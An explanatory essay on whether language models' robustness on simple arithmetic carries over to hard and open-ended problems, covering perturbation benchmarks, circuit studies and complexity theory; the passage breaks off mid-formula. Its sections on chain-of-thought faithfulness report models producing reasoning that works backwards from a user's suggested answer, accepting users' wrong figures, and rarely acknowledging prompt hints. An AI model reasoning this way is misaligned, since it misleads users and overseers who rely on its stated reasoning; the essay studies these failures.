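# Does robust reasoning on simple arithmetic predict robust reasoning on hard and open-ended problems?

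## What is being predicted, and why arithmetic is used to test it

Reasoning robustness is how reliably a language model's answers stay correct when something that should not matter changes, or when the model is given an error it should reject. Researchers often measure it on simple arithmetic, especially school word problems. But people also use these models for medical questions, contracts, software and research mathematics, where mistakes are more serious and good tests are harder to build. It is not obvious that robustness on arithmetic transfers, or carries over, to these tasks.

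A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions over and over. In 2022 researchers noticed that these models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The steps a model writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write a chain of thought without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

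Researchers disagree about what the steps mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that writing them improves accuracy, but says that the text need not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". If Mitchell is right, a correct answer with tidy steps is fairly weak evidence of sound reasoning, because the model may have used a shortcut, a way of reaching accepted answers that skips the reasoning the task calls for and fails when conditions change.

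Accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, can fail to reveal shortcuts. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks how many 6-seat buses a school needs for a trip if it has 67 classrooms with 66 students each. An early version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out 737, already a whole number, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that a fraction of a bus is impossible. When the researchers generated more problems like it, the model made this mistake 20% of the time if the right answer was a prime number, and much less often if the answer had many divisors. The model would therefore have scored well on a test set with few prime answers.

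### One sum, disturbed four ways

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a two-step problem that will serve as the running example. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many clips does she sell in all? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a problem, or to the reasoning written so far, made to see whether the answer changes. The mildest kind swaps the numbers. With 86 clips in April, the answer becomes 129. A model that had a method for the original problem should solve the new one, but a model that had only memorised the original may not. The test set GSM-Symbolic applies this idea on a large scale. Another kind adds an irrelevant clause, such as "six of the May clips were blue". The answer is still 72, but a model that habitually uses every number it is given might subtract the six and answer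 66.

The other two tests give the model a mistake. In one, the experimenter writes the start of the chain of thought, including the line "48/2 = 26", and the model continues from there. If it answers 74, that is error propagation. It may instead correct the mistake. It may also answer 72 without mentioning the 26, which is a silent bypass. In that case the answer is right, but the written step evidently did not produce it. In the last test, the user makes the mistake, forgetting to halve and saying, "I think it's 96". If the model accepts this figure instead of correcting it, that is sycophancy.

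A model could do well on some of these and badly on others. New numbers only require it to repeat a calculation, whereas the user's 96 tests whether it will keep to its calculation when that means disagreeing with the user. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* notes that developers train most language models to give pleasing responses.

### What arithmetic offers the experimenter

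Natalia's problem comes from GSM8K, the standard collection of grade-school word problems. Human writers composed its 8,500 problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Anyone can turn such a problem into a template and generate any number of variants, because the correct answer can be calculated from the new numbers. A program can also score the answers without a judge. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), a short program compares the last number in the model's text with the correct answer.

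This convenience has drawbacks. A program that checks only the final number does not assess the model's reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues already observed that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. The answer key can also be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answer to one more (9% in total, although their text puts the error rate at 5%). About half of the mistakes that models appeared to make on the original questions disappeared after these changes.

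Arithmetic problems can also be made any size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) uses this to find the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, size means the larger of the two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, instructed to reply with only the integer, got every product right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. The measure can distinguish models with the same accuracy. Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 both score 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but one makes its first mistake at size 34 and the other at size 43. However, the measure is sensitive to prompt wording, which moved a third version's error-free limit anywhere between 26 and 43.

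Sato also offers a reason to expect transfer. Multiplication turns up inside larger problems, and a wrong product in the middle of a long argument can spoil everything after it. This is a sound reason to expect bad arithmetic to hurt a model's performance on any hard problem that contains arithmetic (unless the model has a calculator), but a model that is good at arithmetic may still choose the wrong approach. A model can also make arithmetic mistakes and be strong elsewhere. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the same GPT-5.2 had the top score, 31.3%, on a test of research-level mathematics in early March 2026. The two results are compatible, since Sato's multiplication test allowed no written steps and nobody attempts research problems without them.

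### From sums to other work

Going from a result on arithmetic to a prediction about medical advice, for example, requires three inferences, each of which can fail separately.

Robust reasoning on simple arithmetic might predict robust reasoning on three kinds of problem. The first is new instances of the problems tested, with 48 clips changed to 86, or Natalia changed to a boy selling pencils. The second is harder problems in the same field, such as longer word problems, competition questions and eventually theorems. The third is problems in other fields, such as a diagnosis or a contract dispute. A model that solves Natalia's problem whatever the numbers has shown that it has a general method for that problem, but not that it has one for olympiad geometry.

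The prediction has the most doubters when it extends to other domains. Zou, a researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum, says that training on problems with concrete solutions does not translate well to more open-ended tasks, such as working out what a person believes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Others hope that some habits, such as rechecking a line that looks off or ignoring an irrelevant detail, are much the same in every subject. If they are, an arithmetic test could detect them.

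### Difficulty and checkability

Arithmetic is easier than clinical judgement, and its answers are easier to check. Checkability is how easily and reliably one can show that an answer is right or wrong, however hard the answer is to find.

| | Cheap and sure to check | Costly or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Grade-school sums | Choosing the warmer of two thank-you notes |
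| **Hard to do** | Computer-checked proofs, large sudokus | Much clinical and legal judgement |

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, illustrates the lower left cell with sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check once the grid is finished. Mathematics now has a much larger example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.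 The check did not require anyone to follow the argument, and the mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

Proofs written in ordinary prose can be hard to grade. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes a June 2026 trial in which AI systems attempted ten research problems. Paid experts met for two days to grade the answers but could not quite settle whether the best system had solved six or seven. A proof can therefore belong in either column of the table, depending on how it is written.

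A test of transfer needs to separate difficulty from checkability. Suppose that a model ignores irrelevant details in word problems but is misled by them in patient notes. The notes are harder and also lack an answer key, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the errors. To separate the two, one could compare sums with formal proofs, which differ mainly in difficulty, and with thank-you notes, which differ mainly in checkability. Checkability may matter more than difficulty because, according to Quanta Magazine, code that runs or a proof that holds gives developers a convenient training signal, and most judgement calls do not.

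### Harder for whom?

"Harder" has at least three meanings here. A problem can be hard for people, it can take many steps, or a given model can fail it often, which is model-relative difficulty. To put a number on that last kind, researchers borrow the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and relates them like this:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

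The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two. It is 50% when the gap is 0, 88% when the gap is +2, and 12% when the gap is −2.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted this formula to the published results of thousands of language models, including 5,870 on GSM8K, and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with more familiar measures. On GSM8K, problems with more steps tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On MATH, a set of harder problems, the correlation was −0.08. School grade and similar human measures of difficulty mostly did little better. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that lengthening a problem makes it harder for a model.

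The formula also implies that the same disturbance can lower accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones, so a larger drop on hard problems does not by itself mean that the model reasons less robustly there. If an irrelevant clause adds 1 to the difficulty of every problem, accuracy falls from 98% to 95% where the gap was 4, and from 50% to 27% where it was 0.

The Rasch model assumes that each language model has a single ability that applies to every question. If that were true, arithmetic would rank models correctly on theorems and diagnoses as well as sums, and most of the question about transfer would be settled. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that two models with similar overall scores can be strong on different groups of questions, and adds a term to the formula for how well a particular model suits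 a particular question.

### The ceiling

Besides GSM8K, four test sets come up again and again in this field:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects logic puzzles, counting tasks and the like on which earlier models did worse than the average person.
- GPQA has graduate-level science questions, also multiple-choice.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

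They span a wide range of difficulty, but all of them have an answer key. None gets out of the left-hand column.

Models have progressed quickly from grade-school problems to research mathematics. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the trend in their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. GPT-4 reached 92%, and in 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts. For 2026, Understanding AI lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 706 significant results from OpenAI on a single day in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

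Plain grade-school sums no longer tell us much about how the strongest models differ. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test set saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are within statistical noise. It found this in 29 of the 60 sets it examined. The Rasch formula shows why. Suppose two models have abilities 4 and 6 units above the difficulty of some sums. Out of 1,000 sums, the first should get about 982 right and the second about 998, and errors in the answer key could easily outnumber that difference. On questions with a difficulty halfway between their abilities, they would score about 27% and 73%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes the general point that a question is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

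Besides perturbing easy problems, researchers can examine models' solutions to them, and there is some direct evidence on whether these solutions predict performance on hard problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only correct solutions to questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly, and tried to predict how 16 newer models would do on the harder questions. Using a language model to compare solutions in pairs cut the prediction error fivefold relative to a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. In mathematics, however, the method failed to beat that baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested, including early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The method also predicts ability rather than robustness, and a model that can solve hard problems may still be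 easy to throw off while solving them.

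## Why a model may solve easy and hard problems in different ways

A language model can answer Natalia's problem straight away, or it can first write that half of 48 is 24 and then add. Either way it gets 72. If a problem needs hundreds of steps that each use the previous result, the model may be unable to answer straight away because of how these models work.

### A fixed number of layers

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention fetches information from other tokens, and a small network then processes it at each position. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey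 of the theory, treats the number of layers as constant, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

This limits what one forward pass can do:

1. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using only what the layers below it produced.
2. A calculation that needs the result of another therefore has to wait for a later layer.
3. Since the number of layers is fixed, one pass has room for only a limited number of dependent steps, however long the problem is.
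4. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, and the count starts again.

A single addition fits within this limit because all the carries can be found at once, even though the school method works them out from right to left. A column receives a carry if some column to its right has digits that add up to 10 or more, and every column in between adds up to at least 9. Each column can be checked without first working out its neighbour's carry.

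Suppose you line up five cups, hear a list of shuffles ("swap the first and the fourth", and so on) and have to give the final order. Each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the last one. You can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 shuffles take about 10 rounds of work. But longer lists still need more rounds, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives this task as an example of one that a transformer of fixed depth can solve at every length only with a chain of thought. In that chain, the model writes the arrangement after each shuffle.

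*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the computational power that written steps add to a transformer depends on how fast the number of steps grows with input length, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best; still only problems that need very little memory |
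| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, if the number of logic gates grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The cups problem is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*. That TC⁰ is smaller is a standard conjecture in complexity theory, and the other claims about what transformers cannot do depend on similar conjectures. The proofs also assume that the model stores its numbers with limited precision. The positive results in the last two rows also require an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture.

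These theorems describe what a transformer with ideal weights could do on inputs of every length. They do not imply that training finds such weights. They also do not imply that a real model fails on a particular list of 1,000 shuffles, since a model with dozens of layers might manage the 10 rounds. The model must fail once the lists are long enough, but the theorems do not give that length.

Arithmetic itself includes both kinds of problem. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), evaluating arithmetic expressions of unlimited length is NC¹-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the cups problem. A bracketed expression that fills a page may therefore have more in common with a long proof than with 48 + 24. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show how a chain of thought can evaluate such expressions. They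 represent a calculation as a network of intermediate results. At each step, attention looks up the earlier results needed for the next one, and the model computes that result and writes it down. The number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of intermediate results.

Natalia's problem takes two dependent operations, and a model can probably do both without writing them out. Its written steps may then be optional, so evidence that it ignores a wrong step there tells us little about how it handles a calculation too long for a single pass. On the longer calculation, a model that is reliably right must be using the text it has written. This is a reason to expect models to rely more on their written steps as the chain of dependent operations grows, and experiments that tamper with the steps can measure that reliance. A longer chain does not guarantee better reasoning, because a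 model that cannot do the calculation can still guess.

The argument is also weaker for problems that are hard for reasons other than length. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 test sets in which writing out steps gave large gains mainly in maths and symbolic logic. Elsewhere the gains were much smaller or negative. Choosing between two thank-you notes, for example, may not involve a long chain of dependent steps.

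### How models add

Within a single pass, a model could still use a proper algorithm for addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for one in four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, which means running the model on one problem, replacing one component's output with its output on a different problem, and measuring how far the answer shifts. The components that matter make up a circuit. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit accounted for 96% of performance on these problems, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough.

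Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Many of them slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because many neurons raise it at once. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because neurons for other patterns still raised the score of the right answer.

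The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might fail on sums that few neurons covered. On the failed sums, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The model's method is therefore weaker on some sums than on others, whereas carrying works equally well on all of them, even if a school pupil who knows it sometimes makes a mistake.

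One limit of this finding is that the researchers chose the types of pattern by eye. Another is that Llama 3 encodes every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues say the results might differ for a model with one token per digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining rotations, much like moving a clock hand forward. That is closer to a general method than a bag of heuristics is. Nikankin and colleagues think that periodic features like these are only part of the mechanism.

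In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something in between when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, used it to draw a graph of which internal features influence which others, and tested the graph by suppressing features in the model itself. The model uses two routes in parallel. One approximates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

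The same study has some of the best evidence for transfer. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used its addition features to find it. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, which finds the month six months after August by adding 8 + 6 and converting 14 back to February.

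So a flaw in how a model adds could well show up in a bibliography or a calendar. But only the addition carries over in these cases. The model first has to recognise that finding the year of a journal volume is an addition problem, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does that. On a hard problem, this recognition may be most of the difficulty.

### The model's account of its method

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and it does not match the two routes they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to how it adds.

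The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, later passes could have used the written digits, and the description might have been truer. The study's other example is more troubling because the misleading text came before the answer. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The graph shows that it had found the 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, it produced chains of thought that ended at those answers.

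In the same test with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it second-guessed itself a little but always came back to the right answer, whatever answer was suggested. Both problems are equally easy to check with a calculator, so the difference is how hard they are for the model. On a test of square roots, this model would have received full marks for reasoning forwards. However, this is only one pair of prompts, and the graph does not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

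*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different kinds of failure. It calls cases like the cosine one actively misleading, because the text describes a process that did not decide the answer. It classes the explanation for 36 + 59 as incomplete but not false. That seems generous, because the explanation included a carry that appears in neither of the traced routes. The paper also cites tests in which other researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests like this can overstate the problem, but the results fit Melanie Mitchell's doubts about what the written steps reveal.

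### What training finds first

Researchers can also train a small model from scratch, so that they know all its training data, and see which method it learns. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, to answer chains of up to five additions and subtractions without writing any steps. When the lines of each problem always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to work through them internally. It got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems right, although it had not been trained on any that long. Patching confirmed that it computed each intermediate result and used it in the next step.

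When the lines came in varying order, accuracy dropped and the model learned a shortcut. Take this problem:

- m = 16 − 5
- z = 11 − m
- b = z + 22

Here m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. The shortcut ignores the variables and combines the numbers using the signs in front of them: 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. If the second line had been z = m − 11, the same shortcut would have given 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is right. The shortcut works whenever no line subtracts a variable. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models when the models had to answer without writing out steps. Both versions of the small model had the same architecture, and the order of the lines in the training data determined which one learned to reason.

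In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked the order in which small transformers learn the parts of a skill during training. For sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the models learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units last, the reverse of the order taught in school. Writing the answer backwards, which should favour the school order, did not change this. The researchers' explanation is that the first digit of one of the numbers helps predict the first digit of the total, while the last digit of one number alone carries no information about any digit of the total, so a model that learns from these relationships starts at the left. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the leading digit in the training answers with a random one, the models also failed to learn the other digits.

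Skills that a model learns at the same time can also interfere with each other. Models trained to sort numbers sometimes returned a number that was not in the list, made of the first three digits of one entry and the last digit of another. Deng and colleagues report a related pattern in multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, where models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens and later add ones that need more. These results don't prove that a large model sorts or multiplies the same way, but they make it hard to assume that a model that gets easy sums right has learned the simple, general rule a teacher would expect.

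### Two rules that agree on every two-digit sum

A general rule and a limited one often give the same answers on easy problems. For example, the school method of addition is general, while a limited method might decide whether a column receives a carry by looking only at the two columns to its right. It carries if the nearer column adds up to 10 or more, or if the nearer column adds up to exactly 9 and the one beyond it adds up to 10 or more.

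| Sum | School method | Two-column rule |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 |
| 36 + 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 457 + 543 | 1000 | 0 |

The rules agree on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, because these sums have only two columns. Testing all 10,000 pairs would therefore not show which rule a model uses, and neither would changing the 48 in Natalia's problem to 86. The rules can differ on three-digit sums. In 457 + 543, the carry into the thousands column starts three columns away, so the second rule misses it. But with random digits, the rules differ on fewer than 1 in 200 three-digit sums, so a model with the wrong rule would still score over 99%. With 20-digit numbers, they differ on about 8% of sums.

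*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its name. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh examples of the kind it trained on. Arbitrary details then determine which model it returns, and nothing in the process favours one that will also work elsewhere. The researchers trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times each, changing only details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The resulting models for each system had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which are designed to probe a particular weakness.

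They distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predict the diagnosis in the training images, so training on those images would push any system towards using them. In the addition example, training doesn't favour either rule. Training that rewards only right answers can suffer from both faults, depending on which shortcuts those answers allow.

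Underspecification does not make the limited rule more likely than the general one. A large language model has seen short sums, long sums and textbooks that explain carrying, which leaves fewer rules that fit its training data. The systems that D'Amour and colleagues studied had much narrower training, but the same reasoning applies wherever tests don't cover the cases that matter. We would expect good results on easy problems, even on thousands of variants, both from a model that can solve the hard ones and from many models that cannot.

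### Does failure show that an ability is missing?

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction and conclude from a failed perturbation that the model never had the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to suspect that the student has memorised the questions. Their version of the argument runs as follows:

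1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer explains its successes best.

The conclusion is a matter of degree, and it holds only if there is no better explanation for the failure. For example, language models are known for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. In that case, the problem is more with the model's input than with its counting. People also fail in predictable ways without lacking the relevant ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

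In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to add two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, and the models got between 73.8% and 99.8% right. When the researchers replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as Y for 7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. They conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule for addition.

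The symbol test supports this less well than the size of the drop suggests. To pass it, a model has to remember ten new symbols, translate the problem, add, and translate the answer back. Someone who adds well could still make mistakes in the translation, so premise 1 does not clearly apply. Their test of whether models that solved A + B also solved B + A is more convincing, because the second problem requires nothing extra. In about 20% of pairs, some of the smaller models solved the first but failed the second. The order should not matter if a model is applying a rule for addition. Larger models were not reliably better. The larger version of Qwen2.5 had far fewer such failures than the smaller one, but some of the larger Llama models had more. Accuracy also fell for numbers of 4 to 6 digits and then rose again for 8 to 10, which is odd if the model repeats the same procedure in every column.

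Even these results are compatible with a real but patchy ability. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics could easily favour one order over the other and still get most sums right, including sums it has never seen. Asking whether such a model grasps addition may be too coarse a question.

The robustness strategy also gets weaker as problems get harder. Perturbing a sum can change just one feature, as swapping A and B does. Adding an irrelevant detail to patient notes also makes them longer, and the detail may look relevant even to a competent doctor. The more a task demands besides the ability being tested, the more ways a model can fail it while still having that ability. So although diagnosis matters more, a failure on Natalia's problem can be better evidence of a missing ability than a similar failure on a diagnosis.

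### Finding the method behind a hard solution

Neither the theory nor the circuit studies can yet show which method a large model uses on a hard problem. The theorems rule out some methods for very long inputs, but they usually leave many others possible, both sound and unsound.

Circuit tracing is slow and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were ones where the method had worked, and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph covers a single output token and usually takes an hour or two to understand. At that rate, tracing a 5,000-token solution to an olympiad problem would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours, unless most of the tokens could be skipped.

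The researchers also tested the model on medical questions. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver tests, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Internally it had represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and suppressing that representation changed the question it suggested. This looks like a doctor's reasoning, though on a textbook case. For a patient with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

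Finding a sound method in the graph would not settle the question either, because models often use several methods at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California made the model answer Sacramento, so this route does affect the answer. Another route goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Both give the right answer, and the graph does not show which would determine the model's answer on a problem where they disagreed.

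## How answers change when the problem is altered or enlarged

Researchers who cannot see which method a model uses can still change the problem and check how the answer changes. Much of what people believe about how robustly models do arithmetic comes from these tests, and some of the best-known results are weaker than they first looked.

### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 versions of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. For 22 of the models, the average score on the new versions was lower than the score on the 100 originals. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

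They also made the problems longer. In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and adding another that takes 25% off any bill over $10 changes it to $18. In the last test, they added a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, all tested in 2024.

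| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy the most, by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini. They suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and do not reason formally. But changing the numbers barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy, and o1-preview did as well with two extra relevant clauses as without them.

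A model might also do well on the original problems because it has seen them before. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and its problems can easily end up in training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model. The new set, GSM1k, closely matched the old one. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes.

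In tests between April and July 2024, the worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. (Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study on Scale AI's website gives 13%.) Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised.

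### How much of the drop is chance?

Most of the drops in GSM-Symbolic are only a few points, and each model's score on the originals comes from 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, that score has a standard error of 4 points, so the same model could easily get 84% on one set of 100 questions and 78% on the next.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original problems as exact and found that most of the drops were statistically significant. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) allowed for chance in both scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better. Its joint test of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general drop. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant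 under their critics' assumptions, but they do not think extensive testing would add much to their main point.

Some of the reported scores also look wrong. Gemma 7B and its chat-tuned version both scored 25.6% on the new problems, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama 3 8B and its chat-tuned version also share a score. These look like copying errors, and they affect both the largest drop in the study (24 points for Gemma 7B) and the largest gain (14 points for Llama 3 8B).

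Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the experiment again on 20 of the open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. Gemma 7B's drop shrank to 0.3 points, and Llama 3 8B's gain became a loss of 7.6. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, fitted separately for each language model:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *u*ₜ + *b* × *V*

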